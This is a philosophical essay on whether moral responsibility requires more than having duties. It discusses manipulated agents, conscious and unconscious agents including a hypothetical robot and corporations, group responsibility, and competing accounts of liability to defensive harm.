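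Perhaps fair opportunity is better understood as a reason why responsibility might require more competence than duty does. Punishing someone imposes a burden on them, and we can ask whether they had a fair chance to avoid it. But you can have a duty without anyone doing anything to you. So it could be unfair to punish the woman who acts morally only to save her life, even if it isn't unfair for her to have the same duties as everyone else. This explanation works best for sanctions. If Hieronymi is right that we don't impose resentment at will, it is less clear that resenting the woman would be unfair.

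Hieronymi holds that moral demands apply even to people who lack the capacity to meet them, which might support a wider gap between having duties and being responsible. But she doesn't conclude that penalising these people is always unfair. She suggests that we may instead have to rethink what sanctions and punishments presuppose. If we can, her view makes it easier to be responsible as well as to have duties, and fair opportunity may fail (a).

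Brink and Nelkin also suggest that how much competence an agent needs to be responsible may depend on the situation. An agent may need less for an obvious and unprovoked assault than for a wrong that is harder to recognise or resist. Teenagers are more susceptible to peer pressure than adults, so we might blame a fourteen-year-old for breaking a window on his own but excuse him, at least partly, for doing it with a group of friends. If so, there is no single level of competence at which people become responsible. This fits the idea that children become responsible for one kind of act at a time, perhaps as they acquire the corresponding duties.

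### Values that somebody else put there

An agent has or lacks each of these abilities and opportunities at the time it acts. Some philosophers think responsibility also depends on how the agent came to be the way it is. In a 1995 book, Mele imagined a philosopher called Beth, whose dean wants her to work as hard as her colleague Ann. The dean has brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth may now be just like Ann in the relevant ways, but many people think that Beth, unlike Ann, doesn't live by her own values.

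In a more violent case from Fischer and Ravizza, scientists secretly give Judith, who has always been peaceful, a very strong desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend she has met for coffee. She could have resisted the desire if, say, that had been the only way to prevent a nuclear war. Fischer and Ravizza don't think she is responsible, because on their theory a mechanism becomes an agent's own only when she takes responsibility for it, and Judith hasn't yet done this. They think she could become responsible later, perhaps by finding out about the manipulation and accepting its results.

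History passes (b) more easily than the other candidates. The scientists haven't stopped Judith from knowing that she shouldn't hit her friend, or from seeing why, so she seems to have a duty not to do it even on the thick account. If she had too little control left to have a duty, the problem would be her lack of control, not her history.

The disagreement is about (a). Michael Bratman thinks Judith is culpable, because the desire was strong but not irresistible. He also imagines a neurosurgeon giving him, without his consent, a new set of desires that fit together well and respond strongly to reasons. The surgeon has acted wrongly, but Bratman thinks she may still have created a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza reply that blaming Judith is too severe. It probably is, but the strength of her desire may explain why better than its origin does. If a brain tumour had suddenly given her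 the same desire, we would feel much the same sympathy.

A case without a powerful urge is therefore more useful. Fischer and Ravizza describe Mary, who had always supported a right to abortion until a surgeon secretly gave her the opposite values. She would change her mind again if she recognised good reasons to. They think she isn't responsible for choices based on her new values, at least at first, because the choices aren't really hers. But many people get their deepest values from parents who never asked for their consent either. Fischer and Ravizza need the later step of taking responsibility to explain the difference. It isn't obvious why Mary would need to take that step before we could blame her for, say, knowingly spreading lies about a clinic.

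Fischer and Ravizza also appeal to drunkenness to show that history sometimes matters. If two people are equally out of control, but only one of them chose to drink, we may hold that one responsible for what happens next. Bratman answers that these cases show only that history can make someone responsible who lacks control at the time, not that someone who has control also needs the right history. Fischer and Ravizza admit that the cases aren't decisive, but think it would be odd if history mattered only when control was missing. That may not be so odd, because we ask how someone came to be drunk to find out whether he had control earlier, and that question doesn't arise if he has control now.

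Taking responsibility also includes seeing yourself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment. Mele tests this requirement with Phil, who becomes convinced that determinism is true and that moral responsibility is only a useful myth, but still cares about other people's welfare. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Phil isn't responsible, and compare him to a sailor with a broken rudder, who can only be passive about where his boat goes. Phil still knows right from wrong and can control himself as well as before, so he presumably has all his old duties. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, he is the sort of agent that the Complex View says is possible. But it is hard to believe that he could exempt himself from blame by changing his mind about philosophy, and it seems more likely that their theory requires too much.

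### How demanding are duties?

A defender of the Simple View can rule out most of these candidates by setting stricter conditions for having a duty. If having a duty requires seeing the point of it, then receptivity to the underlying moral reasons and moral understanding both fail (b). If it also requires dependable control, regular reactivity fails (b) too. If it requires a fair opportunity to fulfil the duty, so does fair opportunity. The only remaining candidate is history, which may fail (a).

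Each of these additions means someone who seemed to do wrong didn't. With the first, the man who can't see why pain matters does nothing wrong when he stabs someone. With the second, the woman who would do the right thing only to save her life does nothing wrong by shouting at her children. With the third, the coerced getaway driver does nothing wrong, and there is nothing to excuse. The thin account avoids all these results, but it makes it harder to explain why someone who knows an act is wrong and can avoid it should never be to blame.

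| Candidate | (a) Needed for responsibility? | (b) Not already needed for duties? | Passes both parts on whose premises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptivity to the actual moral reason | Yes, according to Todd and Tognazzini | Yes on a thin account, no on a thick one | Todd and Tognazzini's, together with a thin account |
| Regular reactivity | Yes for Brink and Nelkin, at least for full responsibility; Fischer and Ravizza require less | Yes if a bare ability to comply is enough for a duty, no if duties need dependable control | Brink and Nelkin's, if a lack of it removes all blame and duties need only a bare ability |
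| Moral understanding | Yes for Semler; doubtful if incapacities excuse only by making it harder to comply | Yes on a thin account, no on a thick one | Semler's |
| Free will | Yes for Pereboom and Haji | No for Haji | Pereboom's, if the "ought" he keeps can amount to a duty |
| Fair opportunity | Yes for Brink and Nelkin; Morse doubts that it is a separate condition | Yes if duties can bind people who have no fair chance to fulfil them | Brink and Nelkin's, if a lasting lack of competence can leave duties in place |
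| History | Yes for Fischer and Ravizza, no for Bratman | Yes on both thin and thick accounts | Fischer and Ravizza's |

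## Must an agent be conscious to be responsible, and what do corporations show?

Consciousness, in the sense of having experiences, is perhaps the most disputed of the proposed further conditions on responsibility. If you touch a hot stove, you pull your hand away, shout and take more care next time, but you also feel pain. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that would say and do everything you do without feeling anything. They disagree about whether a zombie that burned somebody else could be to blame for it.

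Consciousness supports the Complex View only if responsibility requires it and duties do not. In that case, we may be able to refute the Simple View with companies and states instead of imaginary people. People often say that companies and states have duties, and hardly anyone thinks that a company feels anything. But some reasons for thinking that responsibility requires consciousness are equally good reasons for thinking that duties do, and on those grounds a company would have no duties and no responsibility.

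### Could a being that feels nothing understand harm?

Himma thinks that moral agency requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and that both presuppose consciousness. On this view, a zombie would have no duties and would do nothing wrong by burning someone. He also argues that it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. This second argument is about how others may respond to an agent, and it affects the agent's duties only because Himma thinks that the concept of having duties includes being accountable. Someone who accepts the argument but rejects that account of duties could end up with a Complex View.

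Carissa Véliz offers a fuller argument in *Moral zombies*. Suppose you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks that understanding someone's pain requires some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though not experience of the same pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. A being that had never felt anything could keep a list of "values" scored by importance, but it would not value anything on the list, and she argues that a being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.

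The claims about understanding and motivation have different implications for duties. If the zombie merely fails to understand pain, it may still know that standing on people's feet is wrong, and it can move, which is enough for a duty on the thin account. But if it can't act for moral reasons at all, no duty can guide it, so anyone who thinks duties must be able to guide us should conclude that it has none. Véliz herself would not separate the two, because she thinks being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions.

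She argues that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, citing people with psychopathy, who may be clever but show no sympathy for their victims. But these people feel pain when they burn themselves, so their case suggests that having felt pain isn't enough to make someone care about other people's pain. It doesn't settle whether caring has to involve feelings.

### Blame with nobody to feel it

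Other arguments concern the one being blamed. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, quotes Robert Sparrow's article on military robots that commit war crimes. Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only if the one punished suffers, and that it is hard to imagine a machine suffering. Véliz likewise says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. Collins extends Sparrow's point to blame, since one important function of blame is to make a wrongdoer feel remorse.

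In *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, Baddorf (2016) develops this idea using David Shoemaker's work on anger. If a colleague humiliates you in a meeting, you probably want more than an apology and better behaviour next time. You want him to appreciate what it was like for you, and Shoemaker thinks he can't do that without feeling some of it himself. Baddorf concludes that a being that can't feel is not a fitting target for this kind of anger, and so is not accountable. He allows that it could be responsible in the weaker senses of attributability and answerability, so we might despise its character or be disappointed by its judgments.

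Baddorf sets aside whether such a being could have obligations, and nothing in his argument counts against its having them. You can owe somebody money without being able to feel bad about not paying. The Complex View needs this sort of argument, in which the further condition for responsibility is the ability to feel what one has done to others.

However, it is hard to explain why an agent would need this ability when it acts. Suppose a reckless driver hits a cyclist and injures his brain in the crash, so that he can never feel remorse again. Trying to make him feel it would be pointless, but he seems no less to blame for the crash. Baddorf could reply that the driver was capable of remorse when he was driving. But if the ability matters because blame aims to produce remorse, it should matter when people blame him, after the crash. Perhaps it matters earlier because someone who can feel remorse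 can also appreciate the danger to the cyclist. That may be true, but it relies on Véliz's claim about understanding, which could affect duties as well.

Resentment also differs from sanctions. An agent that can't suffer may be impossible to punish, but resentment is a response to disregard. A zombie that knows it is hurting your foot and doesn't move because moving is inconvenient seems to disregard you, if a zombie can know things and find them inconvenient.

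### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines that we are helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent, and can give it anything except consciousness. She uses "moral agent" here to mean something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, so the robot must be more than a deontic moral agent. She thinks it would need four capacities (intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) and argues that it could have them all without consciousness.

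To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler points out that most beliefs don't feel like anything. Kaitlyn relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she takes her passport to Zurich, but she doesn't feel anything in believing it. Desires are a harder case, because wanting something often involves a feeling, but Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without longing for it. On a popular theory, a desire is simply a state that combines with beliefs to produce action.

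But Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, and perhaps their unfelt beliefs and desires count as mental only because of how they connect with experiences. Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel defend a view like this, and Baddorf uses it to argue that a being incapable of experience has no mind. If acting intentionally requires a mind, the robot can't act intentionally, and it has no duties either. But Baddorf allows that something without a mind can have states that are *about* the world, as written sentences are, and even that a company can make good or poor moral judgments. So on his view, the robot might still be capable of having duties.

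Moral concepts seem to raise a special problem, because some of them concern feelings. Semler replies that we use a third-person concept of pain whenever we think about somebody else's. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp the concept *morally wrong* without moral emotions. He gives the analogy of a blind woman whose device identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the inferences about red that sighted people do, but he thinks she can't grasp how colours connect with moods. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept *red* and could learn, for example, that blue makes people feel calm.

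This is a good answer about red, but a robot could learn to apply the word "wrong" just as accurately and mean only "what humans call wrong". To rule that out, we would want to see the robot disagree with the people around it about what is wrong and give reasons for its view. Nothing obvious prevents a being without feelings from doing this.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. To be responsive, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short route, and be able to take the longer one because of it. The robot could do all this too, since it could find out that people are in pain by observing them or being told. Véliz would object that it must also feel moved by the reason. Semler thinks this mistakes a usual feature of responsiveness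 for a necessary one. A nurse at the end of a double shift may get up to help a patient while feeling only tired, and we don't say that she was unresponsive to his needs.

One might reply that the nurse's sense of duty grew out of things she felt on other days, whereas nothing has ever mattered to the robot. But concern for others is supposed to be for their sake, and Semler notes that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. If we can want others to be well off without expecting to enjoy it, it is hard to see why a robot that enjoys nothing couldn't want that too.

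Moral understanding is the most difficult capacity for her argument. She relies on Hills's view that it is a set of abilities, none of which seems to require feelings. Against Véliz, she argues that we can often understand things well beyond our own experience. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters morally that another person is one. We have no idea what it is like to be an octopus, but we can understand why it might be wrong to hurt one. And Mel, who has sometimes been sad, would be wrong to think that this alone lets her understand depression.

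As Semler admits, the people in these examples have all felt something, and her claim that a being could have moral understanding without any experience is partly speculative. We may not know what an octopus's pain is like, but we know from our own lives how bad pain can be. The robot would have to take this on trust, like someone who believes a joke is cruel only because a friend told her so. Semler asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt pain should help anyone understand the rest of morality. The comparison with the joke is a fair answer to the first question, but it doesn't help much with the second. Rigging an election is wrong mainly for reasons other than the pain it causes, so the robot might understand why it shouldn't rig elections without understanding why it shouldn't burn people.

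In that case, the robot would still know that burning people is wrong and could avoid it. On the thin account, it would have a duty not to burn anyone, but if responsibility requires moral understanding, it would not be responsible if it did. That would be a Complex View about one kind of wrong. But consciousness would matter only as a means to moral understanding, so anyone who doubts that responsibility requires this understanding could also doubt that it requires consciousness.

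### A company that poisons a river

A company is a more familiar example of something without feelings of its own. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that firms, courts, universities and states can be agents distinct from the people in them. Such a group has something like beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and it acts on both. List argues that social scientists can't explain what these groups do without treating them as agents. For example, they often model the Cold War as a game between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union. He thinks that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because treating them as one doesn't help us explain what they do.

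Suppose a chemical company has an old tank of solvent beside a river. Its three directors have agreed to postpone repairing the tank only if the answer to each of three questions is yes, and to settle each question by majority vote.

| | Is a leak unlikely this year? | Would a leak miss the town's drinking water? | Does the money have a more urgent use? | Postpone the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
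| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes |

The company postpones the repair, even though every director would have repaired the tank if the decision had been hers alone. The tank bursts, and people in the town fall ill. We might blame the directors for not abandoning the procedure once they saw where it led. But if we say that the company decided to take the risk, we can't just mean that the directors thought it should.

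Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), which Collins quotes, gives three conditions under which an agent, including a group, can be to blame:

- **Normative significance.** The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. The company can repair the tank or leave a town at risk.
- **Judgmental capacity.** The agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to make moral judgments about the options. The company has an inspector's report, and its board can discuss whether a risk is acceptable. It reached the wrong answer, but it was able to reach the right one.
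- **Relevant control.** The agent has the control it needs to choose between the options. If the board votes for the repair, the money is available and the contractors will come.

None of List and Pettit's conditions clearly adds anything to what the company needs to have a duty. The first describes the company's situation, and any agent with a duty to do something now is in a situation of that kind. On the thin account, the company has a duty to look after the tank if it knows that carelessness with poisons is wrong and is able to be careful. A company with that knowledge and ability also meets the other two conditions. So the conditions fit the Simple View. They would fit the Complex View only if "understanding" meant seeing why it matters that people fall ill, and if an agent could have duties without seeing this.

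Collins thinks the conditions are incomplete. She argues that complex machines can already meet them, since machines can take in evidence and reach conclusions about what someone should do. We might doubt that a machine truly understands its conclusions, but we could doubt the same of a company. Yet we don't think machines are to blame for anything, and she argues that this is because they lack sentience. List accepts the comparison between machines and companies, but he tentatively concludes that artificial systems, like companies, could be responsible moral agents under certain conditions.

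If companies have duties and Baddorf is right about anger, the company had a duty to repair the tank, failed to, and is not accountable. The Simple View would then be false, and most large employers would be counterexamples. Baddorf thinks the townspeople can still disapprove of the company, support sanctions against it, and blame any individuals who behaved badly. But sometimes there are no such individuals. Baddorf describes the Air New Zealand flight that crashed into Mount Erebus in 1979, killing everyone on board. Nobody had told the pilot about a change to the autopilot's route. Investigators found that no particular person had the job of telling him, and that other airlines had similarly informal arrangements.

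Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have an equivalent of guilt. Some internal disorder might alert it to what it has done and lead it to apologise and change its ways, as guilt does in a person. Baddorf objects that this misses something distinctive about the anger we feel when someone wrongs us. A gym teacher might embarrass a pupil so that he notices his mistakes, apologises to his teammates and plays better, although he has done nothing morally wrong. Baddorf thinks that when we are angry with a wrongdoer, we want him to appreciate what he did partly by feeling pain.

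That may be true of anger between two people, but it is less clear that the townspeople want the company to be in pain. They may want it to admit what it did, pay for their treatment and replace the tank, all of which it can do. If it did these things only to protect its share price, they would probably still resent it, but their complaint would be about its motives.

Anyone who holds the Simple View and thinks that responsibility requires consciousness has to say that a company without consciousness has no duties. On this view, if the company refused to pay its staff, it would not have wronged them, though its managers might have. This is hard to accept in the case of the tank, because no director had the power to order the repair and none favoured postponing it.

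### Can the members do the feeling?

Collins thinks that groups acquire something like sentience from their members. In *I, Volkswagen* (2022), she argues that an agent can be to blame only if it is capable of what she calls moral self-awareness. Companies have this capacity, in her view, because they are literally made of people.

Baddorf rejects a related suggestion. Some philosophers think that a man called Otto, who has a poor memory and writes everything down, keeps part of his mind in his notebook. Even if they are right, Baddorf says, the notebook is part of *Otto's* mind, and there is no second mind that belongs to Otto and the notebook together. In the same way, if Brown lies awake thinking about the poisoned river, the remorse seems to be Brown's.

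Companies do many things through their members. When a director signs a contract on the company's behalf, the company has signed it. But if I authorise you to feel sorry on my behalf, I haven't felt sorry. Collins's view doesn't depend on authorisation, since she treats members as parts of the company, more like its nerves than its lawyers. However, members have experiences of their own and nerves don't, so we could mistake a member's experiences for the company's.

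If Collins is right, actual companies have duties and are responsible, as the Simple View predicts. But she thinks a group can have duties because of how it makes decisions, even if its members feel nothing. If zombies replaced everyone at the chemical company and followed the same procedures, the company would keep its duties but could no longer be to blame. So hers is a Complex View, even though it implies that no existing company has duties without responsibility. She also accepts a surprising consequence of her view, that if companies can borrow enough sentience to be blameworthy, they may also have some moral rights of their own.

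Semler's view also makes companies less useful as evidence about whether responsibility requires consciousness. She notes that a company contains conscious people, so someone who thinks responsibility requires consciousness can accept that companies are responsible and still deny that her robot could be. This is one reason she argues from the four capacities and doesn't rely on companies.

### Groups that are not agents

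The views discussed so far, including the Simple View and the Complex View, all assume that a group must be able to have duties to be responsible. Niels de Haan challenges this assumption in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020). He rejects a principle he calls Type-Symmetry, on which each type of responsibility involves breaking a duty of the same type. If that principle were true, a group could be collectively responsible only if it had broken a collective duty. De Haan argues that a group that isn't an agent can be collectively responsible without having broken a collective duty.

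De Haan uses two cases, one in which people do something together that none of them does individually, and one in which they cause a harm that we can't divide among them. An example of the first would be twenty strangers surrounding a frightened man so that he can't leave a square. No one can surround a man alone, so only the group surrounds him. An example of the second would be a hundred households each pouring a little solvent into a stream. No single household's share makes any difference to the fish, but the total kills them. De Haan thinks that when people break individual or shared duties, the result can be a wrong for which only the group is responsible.

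The strangers and the households don't seem able to have duties as groups. de Haan (2023), in *Group Agents, Moral Competence, and Duty-bearers*, argues that a group can have duties only if it controls how its goals are revised and other agents can't interfere with this whenever they like. An organised group such as a company may have this control, but a group that merely shares a purpose necessarily lacks it. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, thinks that responsible groups are more varied than philosophers usually suppose. He points out that we direct attitudes like resentment at groups that lack some of the capacities of a fully formed agent. But people also get angry with objects such as printers, so we still need a reason to think that such attitudes are fitting.

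One could resist the conclusion by saying that each household is partly responsible for the dead fish, and that this leaves nothing for the group to be responsible for. This is more convincing if the households knew about one another. If each reasonably believed that it was the only one pouring solvent into the stream, it would be harsh to hold any of them responsible for killing the fish, even if they were all wrong to pour it. But then it is also less clear why the hundred together should be to blame, and not just unlucky that their small wrongs added up.

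Even if de Haan is right, his argument does limited damage to the two views. Both are about what makes an *agent* responsible, and the strangers in the square are not an agent. The group's responsibility also depends on its members having broken duties of their own, so there would still be no responsibility in a world where nobody could have duties. His argument would, however, refute the more general principle that whatever is responsible must itself be able to have duties. De Haan says that his conclusion doesn't upset any work on the responsibility of individuals.

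His conclusion is harder to combine with a consciousness requirement. The twenty strangers have no procedure for making decisions and no shared experience of remorse. If they can be accountable as a group, either accountability doesn't require a being that can feel what it has done, or the feelings of the separate members are enough. The man in the square may well be angry with the whole crowd, but its members can understand how frightened he was only as individuals.

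## Does losing protection against harm depend on duties, responsibility or blame?

So far, responsibility has mattered because of blame, which comes after a harm, but it may also matter beforehand. If somebody has to get hurt, and one person is responsible for this, perhaps she should be the one hurt, even if nobody would blame her. Philosophers discuss this idea mainly in debates about self-defence.

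An agent is *liable to defensive harm* if it has no right against suffering that harm in someone else's defence, usually because of something it has done. Liability is different from desert. McMahan points out in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) that if someone deserved to die, there would be a reason to kill him even when nobody else was in danger. If an armed attacker is only liable to be killed, the reason to kill him disappears once he drops his gun.

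Being liable to harm also differs from being harmed as the lesser evil. Suppose an engineer turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), the usual view is that the one person keeps his right not to be killed, and that the engineer permissibly overrides it. That is why many people think someone owes compensation for his death. Someone trying to murder you has no such claim if you kill him in self-defence, can't complain, and may not fight back. We also can't justify killing him by counting lives, since one person dies either way.

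Five cases bring out the differences between the main accounts of liability:

- A man who hates you drives a truck at you across a meadow.
- A careful driver looks after her car, but a freak fault sends it veering towards a pedestrian.
- A four-year-old is cross with her babysitter, finds a loaded gun and aims it at him. She knows that guns hurt people and that hurting people is wrong.
- The wind blows a woman down a well. She will survive, because you are at the bottom and will break her fall, but she will crush you to death.
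- A boulder falls off a cliff towards you.

In each case, the person in danger can survive only by destroying whatever is coming.

### Thomson: violating a right without doing anything

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, begins with a man who hates you and is trying to run you over with a truck, then removes his bad features one at a time. Nearly everyone agrees that you may stop him by blowing up the truck with an anti-tank gun. Now suppose the driver has nothing against you, but a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks blowing up the truck would still be permissible, not merely excusable. If she is right, the first driver's fault was not what made it permissible to kill him. She adds that killing him can't have been punishment, because private citizens may not punish people, and because you may not blow up the truck if shouting a warning would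 be enough.

Thomson then considers a case without aggression. A villain pushes a fat man, who is eating a picnic, off a cliff. If you do nothing, he will land on you and live, but you will die. You can save yourself by moving your awning, which will deflect him onto the road below and kill him. Thomson thinks you may do so, even though he isn't attacking you or doing anything else. Like the two drivers, he will kill you if you don't kill him. Someone who is merely falling can kill you in the same sense that a piano kills Alfred if it falls on him.

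You may not, however, kill a bystander to save yourself. If you are starving in a dungeon and your captors put a plump baby in with you, you may not eat it. If a subway train is coming, you may not pull another worker out of the only alcove. These people won't kill you, so they keep their right not to be killed. *In defense of no one* (Bowen, 2025) quotes Thomson's explanation that the drivers and the fat man "will otherwise violate your rights that they not kill you", and so have no right that you not kill them.

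According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson defends the surprising claim that a falling man could violate a right. She reasons that he has no right to kill you, so he has a duty not to, and he will fail in that duty if he lands on you. Her reasoning makes duties easier to have than even the thin account does, since the falling man can't avoid landing on you.

Several critics reply that a boulder has no right to kill you either, so on Thomson's view it should also have a duty not to fall on you. The encyclopedia suggests, following Frances Kamm, that Thomson could restrict her view to moral agents, which would include the falling man even though he isn't exercising his agency as he falls. The encyclopedia also points out that we sometimes fail in duties without exercising agency, as when someone forgets to meet a friend for lunch. But people who forget lunch could usually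 have written it in a diary, and the falling man could have done nothing comparable.

Helen Frowe raises a different problem for Thomson's view that agency makes no difference to whether a person violates your rights. If someone maliciously blocks your only way out of a fire, he seems liable to defensive harm. If agency makes no difference, someone who has fainted in the doorway should be liable too. But Thomson thinks you may not kill innocent people who are merely in your way.

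### Otsuka and McMahan: responsible but not to blame

Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that someone who falls on you through no choice of her own has the same protection against harm as a bystander. Suppose you can stop a runaway trolley only with a grenade that will also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. Otsuka thinks throwing it would be wrong. He can't see how it could then be right to throw it if she were trapped inside the trolley, since only her location has changed. And if you may not destroy the trolley with her in it, it is hard to see why you may kill her when her own body is hurtling towards you.

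McMahan agrees with the conclusion but pointed out that some people would permit the first killing, as a side effect of stopping the trolley. Otsuka therefore used another version of the subway case, in which you can get into the alcove only by crushing the person already there. Killing her is then the same event as reaching safety, just as destroying the falling woman is the same event as removing the danger. Most people would probably say that you may not crush the person in the alcove. But McMahan accepts that most people also think you may kill someone who is falling on you, so they would have to give up a fairly firm belief to accept the argument.

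For Otsuka and McMahan, a person who poses a threat is liable only if she is morally responsible for it, but she need not be to blame. Otsuka imagines that you hold out your hand to a foreign dignitary at a reception, and somebody secretly projects a hologram of a pistol onto it. The dignitary is used to attempts on her life, so she reasonably concludes that you are an assassin and draws a gun. She isn't to blame, but Otsuka thinks she is responsible for the threat because she is of sound mind, in control of what she is doing and aware of the likely consequences. She has gambled that the person she is about to shoot is an attacker. If she is wrong, he thinks it fair that she should bear the harm, much as it is fair for an investor to bear the loss when her shares fall.

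McMahan makes a similar point about the careful driver, who chose to drive knowing that there was a tiny risk of losing control. The pedestrian could also have avoided the danger by staying at home, and McMahan concedes that the moral difference between them is slight. But only one of them can survive, so he thinks the driver should bear all of the harm. If they could share the harm, for example by each suffering an injury, the pedestrian might have to accept some of it.

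This sense of responsibility differs from accountability, since nobody thinks it would be fair to resent the driver. She is responsible in roughly the way that a person who places a bet is responsible for the result. Even this kind of responsibility has limits. McMahan imagines a man whose phone a villain has secretly rigged so that his next call will set off a bomb. The man acts voluntarily but can't foresee the danger, so McMahan thinks he is no more liable than someone who falls off a cliff.

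The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the driver and the man with the phone seem to differ only in degree, because it is always just possible that someone has rigged your phone. Seth Lazar argues that a person does not lose her protection against being killed just by taking a tiny risk and then having terrible luck. The comparison with gambling also looks weaker when a person believes, on good evidence, that she has no choice, since gambles are usually optional. Suppose a homeowner mistakes a stranger at her door for his identical twin, an escaped child-killer, and takes aim to protect her child, as a parent ought to.

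Otsuka has a better argument than the one about investors. Suppose the careful driver has been thrown from the car, and only a small child is left inside as it heads for the pedestrian. The pedestrian seems to have less justification for blowing up the car than if the driver were still in it. If so, the driver's choice to drive must weaken her protection against harm, even though she did nothing blameworthy.

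### Tadros: having a duty to bear the harm

Tadros, in *Duty and Liability*, thinks that liability need not involve losing a right. From 2010, people in Britain who earned more than £150,000 were liable to pay 50 per cent tax on the excess. If the tax was just, they had an enforceable duty to pay it and so no right to keep that money, even though they hadn't forfeited any right by earning it. In the same way, Tadros argues, anyone with an enforceable duty to bear a harm for some purpose has no right against suffering it for that purpose.

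Suppose you could rescue a drowning child but would lose a finger doing so, and morality requires you to do it anyway. You refuse. Tadros thinks somebody else may push you into the pond if this lets the child clamber to safety, even though you will lose the finger. He thinks they may do this even if you are unconscious. Perhaps you have no duties while unconscious, since you cannot do anything, but others may still use your body to the extent that you would have a duty to let them if you were awake.

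He thinks such a duty can sometimes require someone to give up her life. Five people are running from a tiger that will kill them all unless one stays behind to fight it. They draw lots fairly, and Bertha loses. She now has a duty to stay, and if she refuses, the others may throw her to the tiger. Bertha is liable to be killed although she isn't responsible for the tiger.

Tadros agrees that responsibility for a threat is an important source of these duties, but he thinks merely helping to cause a threat can also be a source. Suppose you have given money for twenty years to a charity that, unknown to you and with no reason for suspicion, is a front for killers. He thinks you have a stronger duty to stop them than a stranger does, though you need not give up your life to do it. He also imagines a man who has been well paid to build a remote-controlled plane from a new material. Nobody could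 have known that the material would interfere with the controls. If the plane heads for you, Tadros thinks you may deflect it towards the builder, but you may not drag him in front of you as a shield.

Oliver accepts that duties and liabilities usually go together but denies that the duties produce the liabilities. He thinks the same moral considerations justify both. When someone attacks you, their choice to attack may explain why they have a duty to protect you from what they have started, and it may separately explain why you are permitted to harm them. If so, knowing what an agent has a duty to do can help us work out what it is liable to.

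### Quong: treating people as if they had no rights

Jonathan Quong holds that liability depends on how an agent treats other people. The dignitary is liable because she treats you as if you had no right not to be killed, when you do have that right. Lang (2022) explains in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account* that such a person may be entirely blameless, because her evidence is very good but misleading. Christie (2022) notes that Quong bases this view on the idea that moral demands are distinctly interpersonal. That idea resembles Darwall's view that duties are demands people can make of one another, except that someone can fail to meet Quong's demand without being at fault.

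The careful driver is not liable on this account. The benefits of careful driving justify the practice despite its risks, and this justification doesn't depend on pedestrians having no rights. In deciding to drive to the cinema, she doesn't treat the pedestrian as someone she may run over.

Quong thinks that people may give extra weight to their own lives, which sometimes permits them to kill a person who isn't liable. On his view, the pedestrian doesn't have to accept death, and you may defend yourself against the woman falling down the well. But she hasn't lost any rights, so if she also has a weapon, she may defend herself against you.

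This permission is hard to limit. If you may prefer your own life to an innocent woman's, Quong has to add other principles to explain why you may not eat the baby in the dungeon. Otsuka objects that the pedestrian should have the same permission to prefer his own life whether the driver or the small child is in the car. David Clark argues that Quong's account also leaves out some people who should be liable. Someone might fire at a shed because she wrongly thinks it is empty. She is mistaken about the danger, not about anyone's rights, but she still seems liable to defensive harm.

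### The five cases compared

The table applies the four accounts to the five cases. The verdicts on the child, and most of those under Tadros's account, are inferences from the reasons these philosophers give.

| | Thomson | Otsuka and McMahan | Tadros | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious attacker | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Careful driver | Liable | Liable | Liable to as much harm as she has a duty to bear for the pedestrian, which may not include death | Not liable, but the pedestrian may defend himself |
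| Child with a gun | Liable | Liable only if she is morally responsible | Liable to as much harm as she would have a duty to bear | Liable only if she is morally responsible; otherwise the babysitter may still defend himself |
| Woman in the well | Liable | Not liable | Liable to as much harm as she would have a duty to bear if she could act | Not liable, but you may defend yourself |
| Boulder | Has no rights to lose | Has no rights to lose | Has no rights to lose | Has no rights to lose |

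The choice between the Simple View and the Complex View makes no difference to four of these cases. The malicious attacker, the careful driver and the woman in the well are ordinary adults, so on both views they can have duties and be responsible. The woman did nothing to cause the danger, so she isn't responsible for it even though she has the capacity to be. The boulder has neither capacity, and smashing it wrongs nobody, so no theory of liability is needed to justify doing so.

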